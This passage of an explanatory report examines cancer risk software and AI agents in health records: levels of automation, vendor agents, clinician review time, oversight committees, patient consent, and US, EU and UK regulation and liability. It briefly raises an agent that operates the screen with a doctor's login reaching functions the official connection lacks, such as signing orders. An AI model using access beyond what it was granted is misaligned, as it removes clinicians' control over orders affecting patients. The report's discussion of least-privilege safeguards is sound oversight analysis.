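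| What the software does | What the clinician can see and change | How the clinician can stop it | What happens if the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the risk | The risk and, in a good design, the family history behind it | There is nothing to stop | No MRI |
| Suggests an MRI | The risk and the suggested test, with freedom to choose another | Ignore the suggestion | No MRI |
| Prepares the order for signature | The finished order, which the clinician can edit | Leave it unsigned | No MRI |
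| Messages the patient unless the clinician objects | The draft message, until a deadline | Object before the deadline | The woman reads that she is at high risk |
| Books the scan itself | The appointment, once it exists | Cancel it before the day | The woman has the scan |

The biggest change comes when the software starts to message patients. Until then, a woman doesn't get an MRI unless a clinician acts. Afterwards, doing nothing counts as consent, so messages go out even when the doctor is on holiday. The doctor can't take back a message once the patient has read it, even if the scan is cancelled.

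The error in the family history also becomes harder to catch as the software does more. A doctor who has to explain a 24% risk will probably ask about the woman's mother, but one who is given a finished order may just sign it. If the software books the scan, the woman may be the first person to notice the error.

More clinician control is not always better for patients, though. If the woman's mother really had had breast cancer and nobody had got round to signing the order, the woman would have missed a scan she should have had.

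### What agents in health records do now

The AI agents in large American record systems mostly draft orders for a clinician to sign, but some can message patients or schedule appointments. Oracle (2026), which sells one of these systems, describes an agent that listens to the visit and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions. The physician reviews and approves these orders. Epic (2026) describes a similar tool. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes an add-on that, if the hospital enables it, turns a doctor's spoken instructions into suggested orders.

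With these tools, the doctor gives up less of the decision than the third row of the table suggests, because the doctor has usually already decided on the MRI and said so aloud. The draft may still differ from what the doctor said. Oracle's agent also uses the doctor's favourite orders and the hospital's preferences, so it could fill in the usual scan when the doctor wanted a different one.

The closest real example of software that books the scan itself is a tool for chest X-rays. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, says the tool reads the X-ray report and, if the radiologist recommended follow-up for an unexpected finding, can add the finding to the record and schedule an appointment. Acting on that recommendation is much easier to defend than acting on the tool's own risk estimate. Gerhart doesn't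 say whether a clinician approves the appointment first.

Epic credits the tool with a 69% early detection rate for lung cancer at The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati, compared with a national average of 46%. This is weak evidence, because the hospital's rate may already have been above average before it had the tool.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* quotes Epic's director of AI on an agent that detects an overdue vaccination and notifies the patient through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. The same agent could presumably notify patients about an overdue mammogram.

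The term "autonomous", as companies use it, is too vague to show what an agent may do. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports that one health system, Advocate, has "autonomous agents" for its inpatient pharmacy and for preparing infusion patients' charts. According to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), the pharmacy agent writes summaries for pharmacists, who still verify the medication orders. Other agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. Writing a summary for a pharmacist involves a very different kind of autonomy from messaging a patient, so a hospital needs a list of each agent's permitted actions. Epic promises independence most plainly in billing, where it says its software will complete coding and appeals by itself within limits that each organisation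 sets.

Agents will probably be able to do more in 2027. *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that Agent Factory, Epic's kit for hospitals to build their own agents, will be widely available that year, and that Epic plans to add a new family of prediction models to its record system in March. Epic also plans to let other companies' agents connect to its software in 2027, but its executive did not specify which clinical functions those agents could use (Deans, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, 2026). A hospital could then have a new risk model and an agent able to act on its scores within the same year.

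Limits on the official connection may not be enough. One developer at the event Deans covered pointed out that software that operates the screen as a person would can sometimes reach functions the connection doesn't offer. An agent doing this with a doctor's login might be able to sign an order. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI*, general guidance for university staff, recommends giving agents separate accounts with the least access necessary and requiring human confirmation before they send messages, and both rules would suit a clinic.

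Nearly all these accounts come from the companies and their customers. Yale researchers tested Epic's new prediction model on 3,000 emergency patients, but they examined its forecasts, not what an agent might do with them. One customer, ECU Health, reports no hallucinations (invented facts) in the summaries an agent writes for its transfer nurses. The nurses use the summaries to avoid reading the whole chart, so it isn't clear who would have noticed a hallucination. An evaluation should have specialists check a random sample of an agent's orders and messages, including those clinicians had approved, against the full record.

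### Controls on the screen

Clinicians must answer or dismiss an interruptive alert before they can continue, but they may do so without much thought. They may not respond to a passive alert at all. In *A Mixed-Method Case Study to Evaluate Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, Ridgeway, Pachman and colleagues (2025) examined a passive, non-AI alert at the Mayo Clinic that appeared when a cancer patient reported severe pain, fatigue or another of six symptoms. The alert appeared 23,959 times. Clinicians acknowledged it 88 times and opened the linked list of treatments 13 times. They placed three orders from those lists in almost four years, although the researchers gave nearly 100 presentations to care teams.

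The click counts understate use, since some clinicians read the alert by hovering over it. The trial as a whole did reduce patients' symptoms, but Ridgeway and colleagues think the alerts contributed little. Patients with severe symptoms could get help from a separate team of symptom care managers, and some oncologists saw no need to use the software as well. The oncologists had full control over the advice but hardly used it, and patients probably improved because the care managers had time to help them. For the breast clinic, this favours a worklist with an assigned nurse over another alert during the visit, though the trial didn't compare the two.

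Defaults are much more powerful, judging by the trial in which software ordered palliative care consultations unless oncologists gave a reason for declining. The trial can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of having to give a reason. A default would just as effectively send a woman whose record contains the wrong family history for an MRI, so defaults suit services that do little harm to patients who don't need them.

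Clinicians also need to see what the number is based on. For this woman, "24% with mother's breast cancer, 12% without" would be more useful than a confidence interval, because it shows which fact to check. It is just as important to show which data are missing. In Pennsylvania, a note beside the score about a patient's missing blood tests would have given the oncologist reason to distrust a low risk. The note has to be on the first screen, since most GPs in the Australian simulation did not open every feature. Neither the Pennsylvania nor the Australian study tested whether such displays lead to better decisions.

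If the family history is wrong, the clinician should be able to correct it and get a new score at once. The correction has to change the record itself, because if it changes only the calculator, the software will read the uncorrected entry that night and restore the old score. The correction should also cancel any order or message based on the old score. This doesn't help a woman whose mother's cancer is missing from the record, because her low score doesn't trigger a flag and nobody has a reason to check her family history. Clinicians therefore need to be able to open the calculator for any patient, and patients need a way to report their family history.

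Recorded reasons for overrides can show what is wrong with a tool, as they did in the Australian weight-loss pilot, where one of the most common reasons was that the patient was trying to lose weight. The Mayo alert also offered a choice of responses, but answering was optional, and 23,959 alerts produced only 88 answers, too few for a hospital to learn much from. Requiring an answer would produce more data, but a hurried doctor may pick the first option. It would help if one option was "family history is wrong" and selecting it opened the form to correct it.

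### The time it takes to check

Suppose the breast clinic's software flags 2,000 women a year, and a clinician needs ten minutes per woman to read the notes, check the family history and look for reasons to avoid an MRI.

2,000 × 10 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours.

Reviewing all 2,000 women properly would take about nine weeks of full-time work. If the clinic sets aside only 40 hours, staff have 72 seconds for each woman, which is enough to click "approve" but not to find out whether her mother had cancer. Alternatively, they can review 240 women properly and leave the other 1,760 unreviewed.

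What happens to the 1,760 women whose flags staff have no time to review depends on how much the clinic has delegated to the software. Suppose 5% of the 2,000 flagged women, or 100, have an incorrect family history on record, and the 240 reviews find 12 of them. If the software only prepares orders, the 1,760 wait for a signature, including 1,672 who should have been offered a scan. If it sends messages unless someone objects, approval is a formality. The 1,672 hear promptly, but the other 88 receive a false warning.

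The clinic could flag fewer women, but it would miss some at high risk. It could also have a nurse spend two minutes confirming each family history, which would take 67 hours in total and catch the most common error in this example. Or it could limit each clinician's list to six patients a week, as the University of Pennsylvania did for serious-illness conversations. At ten minutes per patient, each clinician would spend an hour a week, and about seven clinicians could review all 2,000 women in a year. The clinic should work out the staff hours before it sets the threshold.

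### Does a human check add safety or shift blame?

The argument for a human check is that clinicians have information the software lacks, such as which patients in the weight-loss pilot were trying to lose weight. If clinicians caught 80 of the breast clinic's 100 wrong family histories, only 20 women would get an unnecessary MRI.

The objection is that the clinician's check mainly moves the blame. Oracle said in an August 2026 announcement that clinicians "remain responsible for reviewing, editing, and signing all documentation". That rule is reasonable for a doctor with ten minutes, but when a doctor has only 72 seconds, the signature protects the vendor and the hospital better than it protects the patient. The experiments on over-reliance also support the objection, since doctors often accepted wrong advice even when checking it was their only task.

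Hospitals tend to report how often staff accept AI drafts, but an acceptance rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether staff chose well. Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade* covers 14 uses of AI at a 51-hospital system in their first week, and Epic reports that staff at Summit Health accept 92% of AI-written answers for medication approvals without edits. If 100 of the breast clinic's 2,000 draft orders are wrong and staff accept 92% of all the drafts, the 160 they reject could include 80 of the wrong orders, or about eight if staff reject at random.

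A hospital could test whether its reviewers catch errors by putting known errors into test records, mixing these into a reviewer's normal workload and counting how many the reviewer finds. It should also count the correct orders that the reviewer rejects, because review can block good care. A randomised comparison would give stronger evidence. For a low-risk service such as mammogram reminders, the hospital could hold a random half of the messages for approval, send the rest immediately and audit both groups later.

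A hospital's response to a mistake also helps show whether the check is part of a safety system. It is if the hospital looks into both the software's error and the reviewer's workload, and changes one of them. If the hospital only asks who signed, the objectors are right about that hospital. I expect many hospitals to be in between, with a check that catches some errors and a clinician who takes the blame for the rest.

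### Committees and the off switch

Hospital committees usually decide which tools clinicians get. At Stanford Health Care, several groups assess Epic's AI tools, and a formal review covers their fairness, usefulness and reliability, according to *Health systems navigate Epic's growing AI portfolio* in Becker's Hospital Review. Such reviews are worthwhile, but committees are slow and new software is arriving quickly. Epic offers about 120 AI features, and a committee that reviewed one every two weeks would need more than four years to review them all. MedCity News (2026) reports that hospitals can sometimes take a new agent from idea to use in days or weeks. In the same article, Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, says that Agent Factory comes with "existing guardrails and controls". Adam Farren, who runs a competing health-records company, doubts that hospitals are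 ready for it and thinks they should start with agents that each do one narrow job.

Farren has a commercial interest, but his advice is sensible because a committee can check a narrow agent properly. The committee should approve a specific action, such as preparing MRI orders for signature, rather than the tool in general. If the clinic later wants the same software to message patients, the committee should treat that as a new proposal, even if the model hasn't changed.

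A hospital needs a named person, with a deputy, who can raise the model's threshold or switch it off the same day, because a committee that meets once a month would respond too late. If the software normally books 40 scans a week and a data error doubles that number, it would book 160 extra scans before a meeting four weeks later. The case for a named person is based on this reasoning about delay, not on trials. The head of the breast service would be a good choice, since she would have to deal with the cancelled appointments. Before buying the software, the hospital should also check that its own staff can change these settings without waiting for the vendor.

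### What the patient can know and refuse

The hospital has a practical reason to tell the woman in the example what the software used as well as what it concluded, because she is the only person certain to know whose cancer it was. A message could read, "Our records show that your mother had breast cancer at 41. If this is wrong, please tell us." The hospital should also tell her that software produced the estimate, so she knows it can be wrong in this way.

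Some patients don't want to know their risk score. The GPs in the ERICA trial disagreed about whether to share the percentages, and a hospital could avoid much of that disagreement by asking patients in advance. A patient can easily refuse an MRI, but refusing to be scored is harder because the software usually scores everyone overnight. The hospital therefore needs a setting that excludes patients who opt out of scoring, and a woman who opts out should still get her ordinary mammograms.

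Automatic messages are easiest to justify when they contain no news about the patient's own risk. A reminder that a mammogram is due, for example, applies to every woman of screening age. Radiology Business' *Health system harnesses Epic EHR tool to bolster breast imaging uptake* describes a Wisconsin health system where 64% of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were up to date with breast screening, compared with 86% of others. The health system sent bulk messages to overdue patients, and about 13% had a mammogram within six months. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have had one without the message.

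Atlantic Health, in New Jersey, used a better design for its AI phone calls to patients who already had a colonoscopy booked. About half of the patients got the calls and the rest went through the standard process, according to the AMA's *How AI clears the way for colonoscopy screening*. The calls deal with practical matters, such as whether patients can wear their dentures, and come after a doctor has decided on the procedure.

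A message that a woman has a 24% risk of breast cancer may frighten her, and she will have questions. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann, a Texas health system, review and edit the AI's draft comments on test results before patients see them (Memorial Hermann (2026) reports more than 55,000 such messages). A message about cancer risk should get at least as much review, and it should include a phone number that a nurse answers.

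Otherwise the woman may ask a chatbot. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) describes one in the patient portal that answers health questions using the patient's own chart. Epic says this makes the chatbot more accurate and safer, which is plausible when the chart is right. But this woman's chart is wrong, so if she asked why she needed an MRI, the chatbot would probably tell her that her mother had breast cancer.

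## What do the law and regulators require?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees some cancer risk models as medical devices, and Congress has exempted others. A model's legal status depends on what data it reads and how it presents its advice, so two equally accurate models can face very different rules. The European Union and the United Kingdom treat nearly all of these models as devices, though the British checks are much lighter.

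### Device or exempt software?

The American exemption dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain how the FDA, where both work, applies it. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
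2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

A finished laboratory result, such as a haemoglobin of 9.6, counts as medical information and not as a signal.

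In its first final guidance on these criteria, in September 2022, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which fails the third criterion. Under that reading, most cancer risk models counted as devices. The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, reissued it on 29 January, and dropped the statement about risk scores.

Dropping it did not make risk scores exempt. The FDA still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion). One of its examples is a model that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the risk of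 death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. Neither concerns cancer, but a model that estimates five-year breast cancer risk from age, family history and breast density looks much like the first.

Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than an exemption, because the FDA can end it by rewriting its guidance, which does not bind the agency, while only Congress can repeal the exemption. The condition about a single appropriate option is also hard to apply when doctors disagree. For a woman with a 24% lifetime risk of breast cancer, some doctors would offer a yearly MRI and others might prefer more frequent mammograms. Software that lists both can be exempt, but software that recommends only the MRI fails the third criterion and qualifies for discretion only if the MRI is the one appropriate choice. The developer will usually make that judgement first, since it doesn't have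 to submit anything to the FDA.

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA takes into account automation bias, the over-reliance seen in experiments with doctors. It reasons that clinicians rely on software more when they have no time to consider anything else, so it looks at how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates. For this reason, Faruq and Deoras list software as a device when it detects sepsis from patient data and raises an alarm.

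Most cancer decisions can wait a few days, so urgency seldom determines whether a model counts as a device. Models that predict emergencies during treatment are harder to classify. The FDA counts software as a device if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate, partly because the agency considers the decision time-critical. Duke's radiotherapy model also predicted emergency visits and admissions, but it ran once a week and led only to an extra check-up, so its developers could argue that a clinician had time to think.

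The level of automation may matter more as AI agents spread. If software books a scan by itself, the clinician cannot review the basis for it beforehand, so the software would probably fail the fourth criterion. Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, which covers only advice to professionals. A hospital that lets an exempt tool start messaging women about their cancer risk may therefore have turned it into a medical device.

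### The criteria applied to three cancer tools

| Criterion | Family history, mammogram reports and BRCA1 status | Score computed from the mammogram image | Model using thousands of record codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No image or signal analysis | Met | Failed | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Irrelevant after failing the first | Arguable |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met if it offers options | Irrelevant | Arguable, with possible discretion |
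| 4. Basis open to review | Depends on the display | Irrelevant | Arguable |

The first tool is one of the FDA's examples of exempt software. It uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (whether she carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer) to suggest that the clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound. It meets the first criterion because it uses the radiologist's conclusions and a completed genetic test result. If it determined BRCA1 status from raw sequence data, it would be a device.

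The example also depends on the fourth criterion. For this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and show what is known and unknown about the individual patient. A screen that shows only "24%", without the family history behind it, would do poorly on this criterion.

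An image score such as Mirai is a device because it analyses the mammogram, however well its maker explains it. Companies need the FDA's authorisation before they can sell such software. In 2025 the agency authorised Clairity Breast, which estimates five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram. The oncology agent that Ferber and colleagues built would also be a device, since some of its programs analyse tissue images and scans. Software that only tells an oncologist that a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result match a chemotherapy drug's approved label is exempt, according to Faruq and Deoras.

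A model that uses thousands of record codes, such as Park and colleagues' model for pancreatic cancer, is the hardest case. A developer who wanted the exemption would argue that diagnosis codes are neither images nor signals, and that doctors discuss diagnoses all the time. The developer would add that the FDA accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations and asks for background information in plain language "regardless of the complexity of the software". On this argument, a doctor can read how the developers trained the model, which patients they tested it on and how often it was right, and software that then lists possible next steps supports a decision without directing it.

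The case for calling the cancer risk model a device starts with the second criterion. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of each kind of information, and it excludes the cardiovascular model from enforcement discretion if that model adds genetic variants with no established relevance. Many features in Park and colleagues' models have no accepted link to pancreatic cancer. A doctor also can't work out why a particular patient scored 4%, even after reading everything about the model's validation, so on this view the doctor has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

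The second reading seems stronger when the score depends on obscure combinations of codes, because the fourth criterion concerns the recommendation for an individual patient. The first is more convincing when the score uses a few familiar inputs, as EHR-CAT does for blood clots. A developer could strengthen the case for exempting a large model by showing which of the patient's recorded conditions raised the score, though such a list can simplify how the model produced it.

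None of the four criteria for exemption sets a minimum accuracy, so a poor model can be exempt if it comes with a clear explanation, but a risk score based on images needs authorisation even if it is excellent. The law in effect relies on clinicians to notice poor advice, which they can rarely do with a risk score.

### Planned updates

A device's maker normally needs the FDA's agreement before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement used to be a serious obstacle to correcting drift. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes, the tests each must pass, and their likely benefits and risks.

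Suppose a company sells an image score and expects new mammography machines to push the scores up. Its plan could allow it to recalibrate the score for each new machine, provided that the ratio of observed to expected cancers stays within stated limits in test data from several hospitals. If a new version meets those limits, the company can release it without another application. The plan doesn't cover versions that fail. The company also couldn't use the plan to turn a screening score into a tool for diagnosing breast lumps, because that would be a new purpose.

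Exempt software does not need such a plan. Its developer can refit the model without telling the FDA, so hospitals depend on other rules or their contracts to learn that it has changed.

### The rise and fall of the model card

From January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 required certified health record systems that supplied a predictive tool to also supply 31 facts about it. ONC, the federal health IT office, issued the rule and runs the certification programme. It called these facts source attributes, and many people call them a model card. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid.

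HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the information the rule required about a predictive tool: who developed and funded it, its release and revision dates, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to be able to read this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The rule also required information about validation, performance and monitoring plans, and developers had to manage the risks of their predictive tools. HTI-1 did not require a model to be accurate, but a hospital that was offered a pancreatic cancer model could have found out whether anyone had tested it outside the place where it was built.

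ONC proposed removing these duties in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. It still removes the source attributes and the risk-management duty.

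The government gave three main reasons for the decision: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) criticizes the decision but presents these reasons fairly. HHS, the health department that includes ONC, estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion.

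The first reason is plausible, because a GP with ten minutes per patient has no time to read 31 facts about a model. But National Law Review attributes the claim to developers, who have an interest in ending the duty. ONC itself had been trying to create demand, and in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) it urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

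Low use at the bedside is also a poor test of the card's value. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the card's main readers are the committees that choose, buy and monitor software. A committee needs to read the card only before installation and after an update. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* notes that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, and that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

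ONC's argument that the FDA looks after safety is even weaker, because the FDA doesn't review exempt software and has just chosen not to enforce its rules against some tools that are legally devices. ONC has therefore removed a duty partly on the grounds that the FDA oversees safety, even though the FDA may never examine a record-based cancer model.

Hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so for every purchase and update. A large health system will probably get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to read the answers. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters feared vendors would sell removed functions back to hospitals as premium features. It also reports that ONC expects developers to invest their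 savings rather than lower their prices.

Two less noticed parts of HTI-5 directly concern cancer. From January 2027, a record system no longer needs a feature for recording family health history to be certified. ONC expects developers to keep the feature because it is already common, and they probably will, but nobody will check that it works well. After objections that public health systems were not ready for the newer data format, ONC kept the requirement on reporting cases to cancer registries, which hospitals can use to check their models.

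Since 2025, California law has required clinics to disclose when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. Clinics don't need to include this notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health providers that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS applied it expressly to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper checklists as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and clinics have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

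Almost every cancer model uses age or sex, so these duties apply to almost all of them. The rule doesn't ban such inputs, and a hospital could easily defend using age to predict bowel cancer. EHR-CAT would be harder to defend because it gives Asian and Pacific Islander patients a lower score. The hospital might check whether the lower score matches the clot rate among its own Asian patients.

The rule less clearly covers a model that leaves out race but uses the deprivation of a patient's neighbourhood. Providers must search for tools whose inputs measure the protected characteristics themselves, though the general ban on discrimination still applies to other models. The rule is vague about how much effort is reasonable, but HHS has said it will consider a provider's size and what the developer told the provider.

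HTI-5 makes the nondiscrimination rule harder to follow. HTI-1 required developers to disclose source attributes, including whether a tool used specific demographic data, and in 2024 ONC presented these attributes as a way to help clinicians meet their nondiscrimination duties. Hospitals still have to find out whether a model uses race, but the certification programme no longer requires the model's developer to tell them.

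### The European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, and its class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review.

| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
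| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

EU guidance classifies cancer models partly by how much they contribute to the decision. A score that only informs a doctor can stay in class IIa, while one that makes the diagnosis would rank higher. Without this guidance, a literal reading of the rules might put every cancer model in class III, because a missed pancreatic cancer can be fatal. For classes IIa, IIb and III, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker before the software goes on sale. The breast screening tool that is exempt in the United States would therefore need an outside assessment in Germany.

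Software that needs such an assessment and uses AI is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Its makers will have to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous.

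The duty to give staff authority matters most for the breast clinic where reviewers had 72 seconds per woman. It is less clear whether the duty also guarantees them enough time. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time, and a hospital could formally comply by naming a qualified doctor who never has time to read the notes.

Makers must also collect data on performance throughout a system's life. If a model keeps learning after installation, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs become training data, a feedback problem that arises in cancer care. A change does not require a new assessment if the maker planned it and described it in the first one. The FDA's update plans work in much the same way.

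These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for triaging emergency patients, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. The medical-device duties could still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply directly. Meanwhile, the medical device rules already require makers to monitor their products after sale.

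### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, software that estimates an individual patient's cancer risk is usually a medical device too, but the rules there still derive from older EU directives. Much of this software falls into class I, the lowest class. The maker of a class I device declares that it complies with the rules and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). No outside body has to check the accuracy of a class I risk score before GPs use it. The MHRA has planned for years to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

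Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers of medical devices on the British market to run a system for collecting safety data after sale, look for trends and report serious incidents to the MHRA. This system would readily detect a fault that stopped every alert. It is less likely to detect a gradual loss of calibration, because a GP whose patient is diagnosed late may never suspect the software.

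The NHS also requires the software's maker (under safety standard DCB0129) and the organisation that installs it (under DCB0160) to keep a hazard log and have a qualified clinician take responsibility for the safety case. For eRATs, hazards would include a symptom that the GP typed without a code and an alert that appears after the practice has referred the patient. NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use.

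The second standard requires the local organisation to examine how the software fits its own work, and it has no close federal equivalent in the United States. The organisation must make a reasoned argument that the software is safe enough, but it doesn't have to show that patients do better with it, so a practice could meet the standard with a cancer tool that has never affected any patient's stage at diagnosis.

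### Who is liable for a wrong recommendation?

A doctor who follows wrong advice from software can still be negligent. Courts in the United States and Britain mainly ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. Few courts seem to have ruled on a cancer risk score, so the cases below rest on general principles.

Suppose a man tells his GP about rectal bleeding and weight loss, the software estimates his cancer risk at 0.5% because nobody coded either symptom, and the GP sends him home. If guidelines call for referral, the low score is a weak defence, since the GP knew about two symptoms that were missing from the software's data. The GP would have a better defence if the error was hidden from them, such as a fault in the laboratory feed that changed an anaemic patient's result to a normal one.

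Suppose the software correctly warns of a 2.3% risk, the GP dismisses the alert, and another doctor finds bowel cancer nine months later. The stored alert would help the patient's lawyer, but the dismissal isn't automatically negligent. Most patients with a 2.3% risk don't have the cancer, and the GP may have had a good reason, such as a recent clear colonoscopy. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and whether doing so would have a logical basis. A short note of the reason would protect the GP far better than a click on "dismiss".

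The patient must also show that the delay caused harm, which is often the hardest part of a cancer claim. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English GP had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless when it was a lymphoma. The delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, as Massachusetts's highest court did in 2008 in a case of stomach cancer diagnosed late. A patient whose doctor dismissed an alert could therefore receive a large sum in Massachusetts but nothing in England for the same delay.

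These rules may encourage doctors to use software defensively. A doctor is legally safer ordering a test that an alert suggests than explaining later why they didn't, even if the patient gains nothing from it. When the software advises against a test that guidelines recommend, it is safer to follow the guidelines. A model that was better than the guidelines would therefore have little chance to help until the guidelines changed.

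Hospitals can also be liable, for example if they keep using a model they know to be faulty or give reviewers too little time to check it. A worklist creates a particular risk of liability, because a court could well ask why nobody phoned the patients on it.

Claims against software makers are harder to win in the United States. Makers can argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, who then made the decision. The FDA's fourth criterion for exempting software supports this argument, because it requires the software to be meant for clinicians who rely on their own judgement. Contracts may also pass the cost of claims to the hospital.

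The EU is moving some of that risk back to the makers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured patient has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not negligence. A court can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Makers can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update while the software remains under their control. A company that let a cancer model drift for years could therefore face a claim even if the model was accurate when it was sold.
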